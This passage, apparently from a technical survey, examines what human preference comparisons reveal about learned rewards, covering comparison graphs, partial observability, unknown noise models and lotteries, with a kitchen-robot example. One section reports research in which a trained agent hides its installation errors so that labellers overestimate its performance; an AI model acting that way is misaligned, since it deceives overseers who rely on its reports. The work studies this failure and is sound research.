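| RC | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| RW | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| NC | −2 | −1.25 | −0.75 |
| NW | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 |

The squared differences sum to 2.25, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 3. That is the full range of returns, so the bound gives no information here. The intermediate step in the proof gives 1.5. The fitted returns favour rinsing and then waiting, which earns 0 instead of 1, so the actual loss is 1.

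Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the exact choice probabilities, with all six pairs weighted equally, leads to the same mistake. Rinsing scores about 1.20 higher than skipping, and waiting scores about 0.35 higher than chopping.

The gap between the two bounds widens quickly in longer episodes, because η adds up the squared errors on all trajectories. With two states, two actions and ten steps, an error of 0.01 on every trajectory gives 2√η = 20.48, while twice the largest error is 0.02. The bound based on the largest error is therefore more useful, although calculating it requires knowing the true returns.

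The 2025 paper also gives a formula for the least-squares fit, which inverts a matrix on the assumption that the full set of trajectories makes it invertible. With more than one step, the matrix is not invertible, because adding a constant to the rewards at one step and subtracting it at another leaves every return unchanged. A pseudo-inverse, which picks one of the equally good solutions, still gives the correct fitted returns.

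Drago et al. (2026) cite the theorem to support replacing a history-dependent objective with a Markov approximation, with a slight loss in performance. In the kitchen example, the loss is a third of the full range of returns. The size of the loss depends on the returns, though. If chopping dirty vegetables returned −0.5 instead of −2, the best fit would still be wrong about every trajectory, but optimizing it would correctly lead to rinsing and chopping.

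The learned reward also depends on which questions labellers answer. A Markov reward for the kitchen has only two differences to learn, so two well-chosen questions are enough to fit one perfectly to the answers. An analyst who compares RC with NC and RC with RW finds that rinsing adds 3 and chopping adds 1, and she correctly tells the robot to do both. Another analyst, who compares RW with NW and NC with NW, finds that rinsing adds nothing and chopping subtracts 2, so he tells the robot to wait. Comparing RC with NW would show that both models are wrong. The first predicts that labellers choose RC 98% of the time and the second predicts 12%, but the true figure is 73%.

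## Trajectories that are never compared or not fully seen

The two analysts who each asked two questions about the kitchen robot would learn less without the Markov assumption. The first compares RC with NC and with RW, so she can work out the relative returns of those three trajectories, but she learns nothing about NW. The second compares RW and NC each with NW and learns nothing about RC, the best trajectory.

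### The comparison graph

The comparison graph shows what a set of questions determines. It has a point for each trajectory and a line between every two trajectories that labellers compare. Two trajectories belong to the same connected part if a chain of lines joins them. The difference between their returns is then the sum of the log-odds along the chain, divided by β, because the returns of the trajectories in between cancel.

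No chain links different parts, so we can add any constant to all the returns in one part without changing a single choice probability. Within a part, every return function that fits the data must have the same differences. The return functions that fit are therefore exactly those of the form

G′(τ) = G(τ) + cᵢ for every trajectory τ in part i,

where the constants c₁, c₂, … can be any numbers. With n trajectories in m parts, the comparisons determine n − m independent numbers. That is n − 1 if the graph is connected, as it is when labellers compare all pairs.

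The extra constants also loosen the condition on history potentials. When all episodes start in the same state and have the same length, Φ no longer has to be zero on every complete trajectory, only constant within each part. Each part after the first therefore adds one invisible dimension. For either analyst, the number of invisible dimensions rises from three to four, and unlike the first three, the fourth can change what the robot does.

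### A test for harmless constants

Let pᵢ(π) be the probability that policy π produces a trajectory in part i. Averaging the formula for G′ over the policy's trajectories gives

J′(π) = J(π) + c₁ p₁(π) + c₂ p₂(π) + …

If no policy can affect these probabilities, every policy gains the same amount and the ranking stays the same. If the agent can make some part i more or less likely, the comparisons do not determine the best policy, because landing in part i as often as possible is best when cᵢ is very large and avoiding it is best when cᵢ is very negative.

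Suppose labellers compare only kitchen runs with the same first step, RC with RW and NC with NW. The graph then has a rinsed part and an unrinsed part. If the robot always tries to rinse and the tap works half the time, a run is equally likely to fall in either part, whatever the robot does next. The comparisons are therefore enough to show that the robot should chop after a rinse and wait otherwise.

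The constants matter if the robot decides whether to rinse. The best rinsed trajectory has a fitted return of 1 plus the constant for rinsed trajectories, and the best unrinsed trajectory has a fitted return of 0 plus the constant for unrinsed ones. The robot will skip the rinse if the unrinsed constant exceeds the rinsed constant by more than 1.

A learning algorithm has to output some numbers even when the data leave them open. One common tie-breaker is a slight penalty on the squares of the fitted values. Applied to the four returns, it makes each part average zero:

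| Trajectory | True return | Fitted return |
|---|---|---|
| RC | 1 | 0.5 |
| RW | 0 | −0.5 |
| NC | −2 | −1 |
| NW | 0 | 1 |

The fitted returns predict both comparisons correctly, but a robot trained on them skips the rinse and waits. NW has the highest fitted return only because labellers compared it with a very bad trajectory.

One comparison between the parts, such as RW with NW, would determine the gap between the constants. With 100 answers, the log-odds for that pair have a typical error of 0.2, and this error shifts all the returns in one part relative to those in the other. If the analyst links the parts through RC and NC instead, the typical error is 0.47, because labellers rarely choose NC.

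### Answers to the same prompt

People who label data for language models usually compare two answers to the same prompt. Each prompt is a different starting state, so the graph has a separate part for every prompt, even if labellers compare all the answers to each prompt. The constants so form a function c(x) of the prompt x.

Adding a function c(x) of the prompt alone to the reward does not affect which answers the model should give. The user chooses the prompt, so for any mix of prompts the average of c(x) is the same under every policy. Direct preference optimisation uses this freedom, since the log-ratios for a complete answer add up to its return minus the soft value of the prompt, which depends only on the prompt.

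Theorem 3.9 of Skalse and colleagues requires the potential to have the same value at every starting state. Comparing trajectories only within a prompt removes this requirement.

The constants do matter if someone compares scores across prompts. Suppose a developer sends every answer that scores below 0 to a human reviewer. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt could cause bad answers to skip review, without changing any choice between two answers to that prompt.

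Conversations are another exception. If labellers compare only final replies to the same conversation, the constant can depend on everything said before the final reply. This is harmless if training changes only that reply. But the constant can matter if the model also writes the earlier replies, because it then influences which conversation it ends up in, just as the robot that controls the tap influences which part of the graph it ends up in.

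### Episodes of equal length

If labellers compare only episodes of equal length, the graph has at least one part for each length, and the comparisons determine returns only up to a function of length. If the agent can choose whether to finish early, this function may change which policy is best.

Suppose a robot can reach a goal in 5 steps for a return of 5, or loiter for 20 steps for a return of −20. There is no discount. Now add 2 to the reward for every step:

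| Episode | Steps | Original return | Return with 2 more per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Loiter | 20 | −20 | 20 |

All 5-step episodes gain 10 and all 20-step episodes gain 40, so comparisons between episodes of equal length don't change. But loitering now has the higher return. Any addition above 5/3 per step reverses the order.

The added reward is the same at every step, so a Markov assumption does not rule it out. In episodes of fixed length, it would be one of the harmless constants. A history-dependent reward also allows stranger changes, such as a bonus of 30 for episodes that last exactly 20 steps.

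In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox and colleagues (2022) study the partial-return model, in which choices between clips depend on the sum of the rewards within each clip. They prove that when the two clips in a pair have the same length, adding a constant to every reward never changes a preference probability. It can change which policies are optimal, however, if trajectories from the same state can have different lengths. In their example, an agent on a grid loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward makes it gain 1 per step instead, so it does best to avoid the goal forever. Adding a constant doesn't change the optimal policies if all trajectories from each state have the same length, or if the task never ends.

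The problem also appeared in experiments by Knox and colleagues. On grid tasks that end at a goal, the partial-return model performed extremely badly without a correction, whether the preferences were simulated or human. The researchers suggest this may partly explain why studies often give every episode the same length, as the 2017 paper on movie clips did.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one correction. When an episode ends, the agent moves to a state that it never leaves and where every reward is 0. In the example, the trajectory that reaches the goal then has 5 ordinary steps followed by 15 steps with no reward, so labellers can compare it with loitering.

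With β = 1, they would almost always choose the goal under the original reward. If the extra 2 applied only before the episode ended, they would choose loitering 99.3% of the time, so the comparisons would reveal the change. If it also applied to the added steps, the goal would return 45 and loitering 20, so the agent would still go to the goal.

For this to work, some comparisons must include the added steps. If all the clips come from the middle of episodes, the constant stays unknown, but setting the reward to 0 after an episode ends makes it matter.

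Another solution is to model the labeller differently. Knox and colleagues propose that people prefer the clip with less regret, the one that falls less short of the best possible behaviour. Adding 2 to the reward at each step makes loitering the best behaviour, which changes the regrets and therefore the predicted choices. Knox and colleagues prove that, under this model, unlimited comparisons determine the set of optimal policies, at least for Markov rewards.

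They also collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people about a delivery van on a grid, and the regret model described these choices better. This is some evidence about how people judge clips, but the participants had just learned the task's rewards as amounts of money and had practised driving the van. Labellers who have never tried a task may be much worse at judging how far a clip falls short of the best behaviour.

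### Trajectories that nobody compared

A trajectory that appears in no comparison forms a part of its own, so its return can be any number. For the first analyst, that trajectory is NW. Her Markov model assigned it a return of −3, although the true return is 0. If the reward can depend on history, NW's return is undetermined even though NW shares its first step with NC, because the reward for waiting after that step can still be any number.

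Such gaps are unavoidable in long episodes. With two actions and 20 steps there are 1,048,576 trajectories, and 10,000 comparisons can involve at most 20,000, less than 2% of them. A neural network will still score the rest. It may generalise well from similar trajectories, but which trajectories it treats as similar depends on its design and training, and the choice model provides no way to check whether that generalisation is correct.

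Training makes these errors worse because it searches for high scores. Suppose the network's errors on the million uncompared trajectories are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. Most are small, but the largest overestimate will probably be close to 5, and an agent looking for the highest score is likely to find a greatly overestimated trajectory.

The test for harmless constants suggests a partial remedy, which is to keep policies within one part of the graph. The comparisons determine how such policies differ, so we can rank them correctly. If a policy leaves that part 1% of the time, an error of at most 5 on the other trajectories changes its expected return by at most 0.05. The usual penalty on language models for departing from their starting behaviour is a similar remedy, provided that the labelled answers resemble that behaviour.

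A change of environment can also lead the agent to trajectories that labellers never compared. This can happen if the tap starts to fail and labellers never compared runs without a rinse. Skalse and colleagues note that if the states reached in two environments are very different, a reward learned in one and used in the other depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in preference among rewards that fit the data equally well.

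### Labellers who see only part of a trajectory

Comparing every pair is still not enough if labellers miss some of what happens. Lang and colleagues model a labeller who sees an observation o, such as a video or a log file, and gives each trajectory τ that could lie behind it a probability B(τ | o). The labeller then judges the observation by its average return under this belief:

Ḡ(o) = Σ B(τ | o) G(τ), summed over all trajectories.

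The Bradley-Terry formula applies to these averages, so the log-odds of choosing o₁ over o₂ are β [Ḡ(o₁) − Ḡ(o₂)]. This labeller averages over the possibilities before choosing, unlike the labeller of the chopping clip, who settled on one guess.

Their main theorem describes every return function that fits the choices when the analyst knows the beliefs exactly. Each has the form

G′ = G + D + c,

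where c is a constant and D averages to zero under the labeller's belief for every observation. As before, the choice probabilities determine each Ḡ(o) up to a common constant, and a change that averages to zero leaves every Ḡ(o) as it was. Such a change can make one trajectory much better and another much worse, which can alter the best policy.

The theorem also requires D to be the return function of some allowed reward. Lang and colleagues use rewards that depend only on the state, so this requirement can rule out many changes, but it rules out none if the reward may depend on history.

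One of the paper's examples shows the difference. An agent installs Python and can then install the NumPy package. If it installs NumPy successfully without printing anything, the log is the same as if it had not tried. With a reward on states, the comparisons still determine all the returns, because other trajectories pass through the same states. With a history-dependent reward, the return for a quiet success could be lower and the return for not trying higher without changing the comparisons, as long as the average stayed the same. If the change is large enough, the best policy is not to try installing NumPy.

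In the kitchen example, suppose labellers see only the vegetables at the end of a run. They can tell whether whole vegetables are clean or dirty, but chopped ones look the same either way. When they see chopped vegetables, they think there is an 80% chance that the robot rinsed them.

| Trajectory | What labellers see | True return | Alternative return |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC | Chopped vegetables | 1 | 0 |
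| NC | Chopped vegetables | −2 | 2 |
| RW | Whole, clean vegetables | 0 | 0 |
| NW | Whole, dirty vegetables | 0 | 0 |

The average return for chopped vegetables is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4 under the true returns and 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 under the alternative. With β = 1, labellers prefer chopped vegetables to whole ones 60% of the time in both cases. But if a robot is trained on the alternative returns, it chops without rinsing and gets a true return of −2.

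An analyst who assumes that labellers see everything gets a different wrong answer. She gives both RC and NC a return of 0.4, so the robot has no reason to rinse. Lang and colleagues prove a general result about this mistake for cases where each trajectory always produces the same observation. If the truly optimal policy does not look best to labellers, an agent that follows the policy that does look best must make them overestimate its performance more than they would under the optimal policy, give up true return to stop them underestimating it, or both.

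In another of their examples, an agent tries to install software, succeeds half the time, and can hide the error message if it fails. A hidden failure leaves the same log as not trying. With one choice of numbers, where labellers think a hidden failure and no attempt are equally likely, reporting errors has a true expected return of 3.5 and hiding them has 3. But labellers overrate the hidden failures, so hiding appears to be worth 4.5 and the trained agent hides its errors.

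### What the analyst must know about beliefs

To correct for labellers' beliefs, the analyst needs to know β, what labellers saw in each comparison, and how likely they thought each explanation was. Lang and colleagues tried such a correction using the exact choice probabilities of simulated labellers. It led to the best policy in three of four settings, while the standard method failed in all four. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors. There, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the comparisons determine only an average of the two returns. Some ambiguity also remained in one of the three successful settings, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result there to luck.

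Even perfectly known beliefs are not enough unless they vary. Suppose a second group of labellers, with the same values as the first, thinks there is only a 30% chance that the robot rinsed the chopped vegetables. If x and y are the returns of RC and NC, measured relative to waiting, the two groups' answers give

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.4 and 0.3x + 0.7y = −1.1.

The only solution is x = 1 and y = −2, so the ambiguity disappears although nobody has seen whether the robot rinsed.

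This method is sensitive to errors in the assumed beliefs. Suppose the analyst thinks the first group's belief is 70% when it is really 80%. She then finds about 1.5 for RC and −2.2 for NC, so the robot still rinses. But if the second group's true belief were 75%, close to the first group's, the same error would give −0.5 for RC and 2.5 for NC, and the robot would skip the rinse.

Lang and colleagues prove that if exact beliefs would leave no ambiguity, small enough errors in them cause proportionally small errors in the returns. The factor can be large when the beliefs almost leave an ambiguity, as they do when the groups nearly agree.

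People are unlikely to assign probabilities to complete trajectories. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) suggest that labellers think about features instead. The return is a weighted sum of features, as in *Dueling RL*, but labellers apply the weights to the features they believe are present. The return can be any function of the trajectory, so it need not come from a Markov reward. For simplicity, the main part of the paper assumes that labellers give each observation an exact score.

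The kitchen's three features (rinsed, chopped and both) have true weights of 0, −2 and 3. A labeller who sees chopped vegetables has degrees of belief of 0.8, 1 and 0.8 in these features, so the weighted sum is again 0.4. Weights of 0, 2 and −2 would also give 0.4, and they produce the alternative returns in the table.

Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible trajectory are weighted sums of the features that labellers infer from the observations. This condition fails here because no such sum produces the features of RC.

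Ruling out some weights in advance can also remove the ambiguity. If the analyst assumes that rinsing and chopping do not interact, the third weight must be 0. The scores then determine a weight of 0.4 for chopping and 0 for rinsing. These weights are wrong, and they again leave the robot with no reason to rinse.

The analyst doesn't need an exact model of the labeller's beliefs. According to Lang and Forré, a broader model is enough if it leaves no ambiguity and can represent every combination of returns and scores that the true model allows. They propose building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but leave this to future work.

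### Choosing for the worst case

When several returns fit the data and no further data are available, an analyst can choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) develop this approach in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They define a loss for the task, then calculate the largest loss each option could have under any reward that fits the feedback.

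To estimate how much better one policy is than another, let M and m be the largest and smallest differences in their expected returns among the rewards that fit the data. An estimate x can be too low by at most M − x and too high by at most x − m, so the midpoint, (M + m)/2, minimizes the worst-case error, which is then (M − m)/2. Using an arbitrary reward that fits the data could lead to an error twice as large.

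They illustrate the rule with an agent that drives along a three-lane road and receives a reward for each object it passes. After six pieces of feedback, the difference between two policies could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The estimate is therefore 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82, compared with 1.64 for an arbitrary choice from that range. The estimate is quite close to the true difference of 0.39. But the range includes zero, so the feedback does not establish which policy is better.

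The rule also needs limits on the reward. Lazzati and Metelli assume that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Without such a limit, a single trajectory that nobody has compared could make the worst-case error infinite.

The Rob-ReL algorithm only estimates the difference between two policies. Its guarantee covers Markov rewards, and its bound on the amount of data needed grows with the number of states. For history-dependent rewards, each history would count as a state, so the bound would grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

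In the kitchen with the hidden rinse, suppose we know that the returns of RC and NC are both within 3 of the return for waiting. If NC has return y, RC must have return 0.5 − 0.25y to keep the average at 0.4. As y goes from −3 to 3, RC's lead over NC falls from 4.25 to −3.25. Estimating the lead as the midpoint of this range, 0.5, gives a worst-case error of 3.75. The true lead is 3.

For planning, Lazzati and Metelli define the loss as the shortfall from the best policy. The policy that minimizes the worst-case shortfall always chops, but rinses first only about 57% of the time. Its shortfall is at most 1.84, but its true expected return is −0.3, which is lower than the return from always waiting.

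Another cautious rule is to maximise the lowest possible expected return. Under this rule the robot also chops every time, but 80% of the time it rinses first. That rate matches the labellers' belief, so the comparisons determine the policy's expected return exactly, at 0.4.

Rinsing and chopping every time would earn 1, so both rules give up reward here. Neither rule would be needed if labellers watched one run of NC from start to finish and compared it enough times with waiting. Those comparisons would show that NC's return is −2, and the known average of 0.4 would then imply that RC's return is 1.

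## When the data give the order of returns but not their size

The log-odds of a choice give the size of a difference in return only if the analyst knows exactly how labellers make mistakes. So far the curve has been logistic and β has been 1, but in practice an analyst may know neither. To show what each assumption contributes, this section uses x for how much better RC is than waiting and y for how much worse NC is, with true values x = 1 and y = 2. Labellers again see complete kitchen runs and compare every pair.

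### An unknown β

Choice probabilities depend on β and the returns only through the product β [G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)]. Doubling every return and halving β changes no probability. If β is unknown, the return functions that fit the data are therefore

G′(τ) = a G(τ) + c, with a > 0,

each paired with an inverse temperature of β/a. The comparisons still show that y = 2x, but they no longer determine x. Expected returns change in the same way, to a J(π) + c, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

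Labellers can differ in reliability. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each labeller a separate β, which is negative for someone who tends to pick the worse trajectory. The returns are then identified up to a constant and a scale that may be negative. Suppose one labeller picks RC over RW 73% of the time and another picks it 27% of the time. Their answers show that they disagree, but the analyst needs another source to know which of them usually picks the better trajectory.

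Absolute judgements can supply a scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) assumes normally distributed noise whose size may vary between answers, and asks labellers whether an answer's value exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. The distance between the thresholds serves as the unit of return. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and labellers place an answer above 0 in 84% of cases and above 1 in 50%, then its mean value must be 1 and the noise must have a standard deviation of 1.

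### An unknown link

Suppose we know only that labellers choose τ₁ over τ₂ with probability F(G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)), where the link F is an unknown increasing function. A higher probability still means a larger gap in return. Labellers choose RW over NC 88% of the time and RC over RW 73% of the time, so y must be larger than x. But y could be 1.1 times x or 100 times x, because in each case some increasing F fits all the observed probabilities.

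This freedom can change what the robot should do. A robot without memory whose tap works with probability q earns qx − (1 − q)y on average if it always chops. Waiting earns 0, so chopping is better when q is above y/(x + y). That threshold is 2/3 under the true returns, but 0.52 if the analyst settles on y = 1.1x. If the tap works 60% of the time, a robot trained on the analyst's returns would chop and earn −0.2 on average, which is worse than waiting.

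More trajectories can help. Suppose we add a run M in which the robot chops only a few dirty vegetables, for a return of −1, and labellers choose RC over RW, RW over M and M over NC, each 73% of the time. Because the probabilities are equal, the three gaps in return are equal too, whatever F is. The gaps from RW to M and from M to NC add up to y, so y = 2x.

In 1958, Gérard Debreu proved that the same reasoning works in general if the set of options is rich enough. He required that if people choose A over B at least as often as C over D, they also choose A over C at least as often as B over D. He also required the options to cover every intermediate probability. For example, if one option beats B with probability 0.6 and another beats it with probability 0.8, then for every probability in between, some option must beat B with that probability. Under these conditions, choice probabilities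 determine the value of every option up to a positive scale and an additive constant, even though the link is unknown.

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proves a similar result for language models. The main idea is that gaps add up. Suppose two return functions G and G′ both fit the data. An increasing function m then converts each gap under G into the corresponding gap under G′, and it must satisfy

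m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)

whenever three trajectories are separated by gaps of u and v. This is Cauchy's functional equation. If it holds for all u and v in a range, the only increasing solutions are m(u) = au, which just change the scale. In the original kitchen, the only informative case is m(1) + m(2) = m(3), and m(2) = 1.1 m(1) is compatible with it.

The theorem requires gaps of every size up to the largest and, next to each one, further gaps of every sufficiently small size. A finite tree of histories cannot provide these, although coincidences such as M can still determine particular ratios. Comparisons of language model answers can come closer because labellers judge answers to many prompts, provided that the same link applies to all of them. The comparisons still leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt.

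Kallus also proposes three ways to train a model without specifying the link. In a small experiment training the language model Qwen3-0.6B on simulated preferences, the three methods did about as well as direct preference optimisation when the link was logistic, and better as the link moved further from logistic, although two of them were unstable. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) calls recovering the true reward under an unknown link "difficult, if not impossible", and presents a method that uses only the direction of each preference.

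### Labellers who never make mistakes

If labellers always choose the better trajectory and report ties, we learn only the order of the returns, with RC best, the two waiting runs tied, and NC worst. Any positive x and y fit this order. More generally, if f is strictly increasing, replacing every return G(τ) with f(G(τ)) changes none of the labellers' answers. Since a history-dependent reward can produce any returns, the rewards that fit are exactly those whose returns equal f(G) for some strictly increasing f.

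The amount we learn about x and y falls with each assumption we give up:

| What the analyst knows about mistakes | What comparisons determine | Always chopping beats waiting if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic link, β = 1 | x = 1 and y = 2 | 2/3 |
| Logistic link, β unknown | y = 2x | 2/3 |
| Same increasing link for all pairs | y > x > 0 | an unknown value between 1/2 and 1 |
| Labellers make none | x > 0 and y > 0 | an unknown value between 0 and 1 |

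Unreliable labellers reveal more than perfect ones. Skalse and colleagues explain that under the Bradley-Terry model, the error rate depends on the size of the gap between the two returns, so it carries information that a perfect answer lacks. We can always work out a perfect labeller's answers from the choice probabilities, because labellers choose the better trajectory more than half the time, but we cannot work out the probabilities from perfect answers.

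Noise helps only if it has this structure. A labeller who picks the worse run 10% of the time, however much worse it is, reveals nothing beyond the order. Kallus discusses a similar case in which the link may differ from pair to pair, and we know only that it gives tied options equal chances. The probabilities then reveal which option in each pair is better, but not how the sizes of the gaps compare across pairs.

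The advantage of noise also depends on having enough data. At β = 10, labellers choose RW over RC about once in 22,000 comparisons, and NC over RW about once in 485 million. With 1,000 answers for each pair, we would probably see no mistakes and learn only the order. With β close to 0, mistakes are common, but their rate hardly depends on the gap between the returns. Moderately unreliable labellers are therefore the most useful for measuring returns.

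### Repeated rewards and the order of returns

Markov rewards are more constrained, because the same reward contributes to many trajectories. Theorem 3.11 of Skalse and colleagues lists changes to a Markov reward that perfect comparisons of complete trajectories cannot reveal. These are potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, multiplication by a positive number, and any change to the reward for transitions the agent cannot reach. The list is incomplete, since other changes are also undetectable in some environments, and Skalse and colleagues left the exact characterisation open.

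Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that the order of returns alone can determine them up to a positive scale factor and an additive constant. This holds for infinite trajectories and Markov rewards on states and actions when γ is at least 0.5 and labellers compare every conceivable sequence of states and actions.

If we shift and scale the rewards so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, any other reward m lies between them. When γ is at least 0.5, discounted sums of 0s and 1s can take every value between 0 and 1, so some sequence of 0s and 1s has a return of exactly m. That sequence ties with a trajectory that earns m at the first step and 0 forever after. For example, if γ = 0.5 and m = 0.75, the sequence 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, … has a return of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Any other reward function that puts returns in the same order must produce the same tie,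 and therefore the same m.

Skalse and Abate say it is unclear whether γ must be at least 0.5, but some lower limit is necessary. Suppose γ = 0.1 and the possible rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. The first step at which two trajectories' rewards differ decides which trajectory is better, because all later steps together can change the gap by at most about 0.11 times the value of a reward of 1 at that step. Changing the middle reward to 0.6 does not change the order of any trajectories, but the new returns are not a rescaled version of the old ones.

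The result also requires every sequence to be possible. Skalse and Abate note that in a tree-shaped environment, the returns can undergo any increasing transformation. Treating each history as a state produces such a tree, so their theorem does not help with history-dependent rewards. They leave other restrictions on the set of trajectories to future work, and the exact characterisation for Markov rewards in a general environment appears to be open.

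Theorem 3.10 of Skalse and colleagues covers perfect comparisons of fragments of all lengths. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant never changes these comparisons, and neither does changing the rewards of impossible transitions. Any other change that leaves the comparisons the same must preserve the order of the step rewards and keep zero rewards at zero, because labellers can compare single steps with one another and with an empty fragment.

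Within these limits, how much the rewards can change without affecting the order of returns depends on the environment. Suppose there is one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the better action once ties with taking the other action twice, so the only change that preserves the order is scaling both rewards by the same factor. But if every episode ends after a single rewarded step, the sizes of the rewards can change as long as their order and signs stay the same.

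In the kitchen example, a perfect labeller who judges only what happens in a clip would rate the rinse equal to an empty clip under the late-credit reward, but better than one under the early-credit reward. Perfect comparisons of fragments can therefore show where the credit belongs without showing whether y is larger than x. Noisy comparisons of complete runs can show whether y is larger than x, but not where the credit belongs.

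### Choices between lotteries

A perfect labeller can reveal the sizes of returns by choosing between lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories. By Theorem 3.12 of Skalse and colleagues, if the labeller prefers the lottery with the higher expected return, the choices determine a Markov reward up to exactly the three kinds of change listed in Theorem 3.11. The choices therefore determine returns up to a positive scale factor and an added constant.

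The theorem relies on a result by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about choices under risk. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) states that result for rewards that may depend on the entire history.

For example, a labeller could choose between a guaranteed wait and a lottery that produces RC with probability q and NC otherwise. She is indifferent when qx = (1 − q)y, so if she is indifferent at q = 2/3, then y = 2x. Each answer shows whether the current q is too high or too low, so ten questions, each halving the remaining range, are enough to find the q at which she is indifferent to within 0.001.

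Choices between lotteries may imply a different scale for returns than error rates do. Skalse and Abate note that most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than a 50% chance of $2 million. If we explain this choice by expected value, $2 million must be worth less than twice as much to them as $900,000. How often they make mistakes when choosing between two certain outcomes depends on how easily they can tell which is better, so their error rates need not follow the same scale. An agent that maximises expected return needs the scale that governs choices under risk, so anyone who trains it on returns from a Bradley-Terry model assumes that the two scales agree.

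Under some conditions, comparisons of fragments can take the place of lotteries. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, study labellers who take the future into account when judging a fragment. They score it by

Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(last state),

where V is the labeller's estimate of the reward still to come. The labeller's preferences between lotteries must come from a Markov reward, and the choices between fragments must agree with some imagined future whose long-run behaviour does not depend on where it starts. Any r and V that reproduce all the choices then give an r that ranks lotteries over infinite trajectories correctly, even if the labeller is wrong about how the environment works.

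This addresses the earlier problem, where a labeller likes a clip of rinsing because of what it makes possible later. However, the theorem covers Markov rewards on finitely many states, where a fragment can repeat the same step many times. On a finite tree of histories no step repeats, so the order of fragments can again fail to determine the sizes of returns.

### When the order is enough

If outcomes are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, the agent can choose its trajectory. It only needs to know which trajectory is best, and the order of returns shows that.

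When outcomes are uncertain, the best plan can depend on the sizes of returns as well as their order. Suppose a safe plan always returns 1, and a risky plan returns 0 or 3 with equal probability. The risky plan is better, with an expected return of 1.5. If the 3 were 1.5 instead, the three outcomes would stay in the same order, but the risky plan's expected return would fall to 0.75 and the safe plan would be better. Comparisons between trajectories would be the same in both cases, so no number of perfect comparisons can show which plan to choose.

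Even when outcomes are random, the order of returns can be enough to rank some policies. If, for every level of return, one policy is at least as likely as another to reach it, then its expected return is at least as high under any increasing transformation of the returns. In the kitchen where the tap is dry half the time, a robot that remembers whether it rinsed can chop after a rinse and wait otherwise, which earns x/2 on average. Always waiting earns 0 and always chopping earns (x − y)/2 on average, so the robot with memory does best for any positive x and y. Whether a robot without memory should chop or wait depends on whether x is larger than y, which cannot be determined from the order of returns.

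### Scale and the penalty for leaving a reference policy

An unknown scale does not affect which policy has the highest expected return, but it does affect a policy trained with the usual penalty for departing from a reference policy π_ref. With penalty weight λ, the best policy chooses each complete answer τ with probability proportional to

π_ref(τ) exp(G(τ)/λ).

Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and λ = 1. If their returns differ by 1, the trained model gives the better answer 73% of the time. Doubling the gap to 2 raises this to 88%. Adding a constant to both returns does not change these percentages.

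The labellers' reliability therefore affects the trained model. An analyst who does not know β might set it to 1, and would then overestimate every gap if the true β were 2. Two groups of labellers with the same values but different error rates would produce different models, and the more reliable group's model would end up further from the reference.

Kallus avoids this dependence by limiting how far the policy may depart from the reference, instead of fixing λ. In the example, a limit of 0.111 on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the usual measure of this departure, gives 73% whether the gap is 1 or 2, with λ equal to 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.

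This correction works only for a change of scale. Suppose three answers are equally likely under the reference and have returns of 0, 1 and 3. With λ = 1, the model gives the best answer 84% of the time. If we change its return from 3 to 1.5, the share falls to 55%. Changing λ cannot restore the original probabilities of all three answers, because the relative sizes of the gaps between returns have changed. Order alone is therefore not enough for penalised training, even when the outcome of each answer is certain.

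### Optimal policies without a reward

Preferences between lotteries might not come from any reward. Colaço Carr and colleagues ask when an optimal policy exists even without one. They consider finite episodes in which the environment and the policy may depend on the entire history. They call a policy optimal if, from every history that can occur, no other policy leads to a lottery that people prefer.

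They prove that such a policy exists, and that it need not choose actions at random, if the preferences meet these conditions:

- People can rank any two lotteries, possibly as equally good, and the ranking is transitive.
- If B is at least as good as A, then mixing each of them with the same third lottery in the same proportions leaves B's mixture at least as good as A's.

Under the second condition, consistency, improving what happens after one history cannot make the lottery as a whole worse. The proof can therefore work backwards from the last step, with the best action chosen after each history.

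A reward also requires, for instance, that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. One of the paper's examples violates this condition by using a second objective only to break ties. Suppose the kitchen's owner wants the highest expected return and cares about water only when two plans have equal expected returns. She prefers NW to RW because both return 0 and NW uses no water. Subtracting a small amount from the return for water would not reproduce her preferences, since the deduction could outweigh a still smaller gain in expected return. No other reward would reproduce them either, but an optimal policy exists.

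In another example, people consider an event so unacceptable that they rank any plan that might cause it below every plan that cannot, and they compare risky plans only by how likely the event is. Again, an optimal policy exists although no reward expresses these preferences.

Without consistency, there may be no optimal policy. In the paper's counterexample, people want the agent to take a certain action as often as possible if the episode is sure to begin in a particular way, and as rarely as possible otherwise. At the start, the episode might still begin differently, so the best plan never takes the action. Once the episode has begun in that way, the best plan takes the action at the next step, so no policy can be optimal at both points.

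## When an invisible change alters what the agent learns

Return-equivalent rewards have the same best policies for an agent that maximises the total reward that labellers judged. In practice, an agent may discount later rewards, plan only a short way ahead, lose track of the history, or run out of training time. A history potential that no comparison can reveal may then determine what the agent does.

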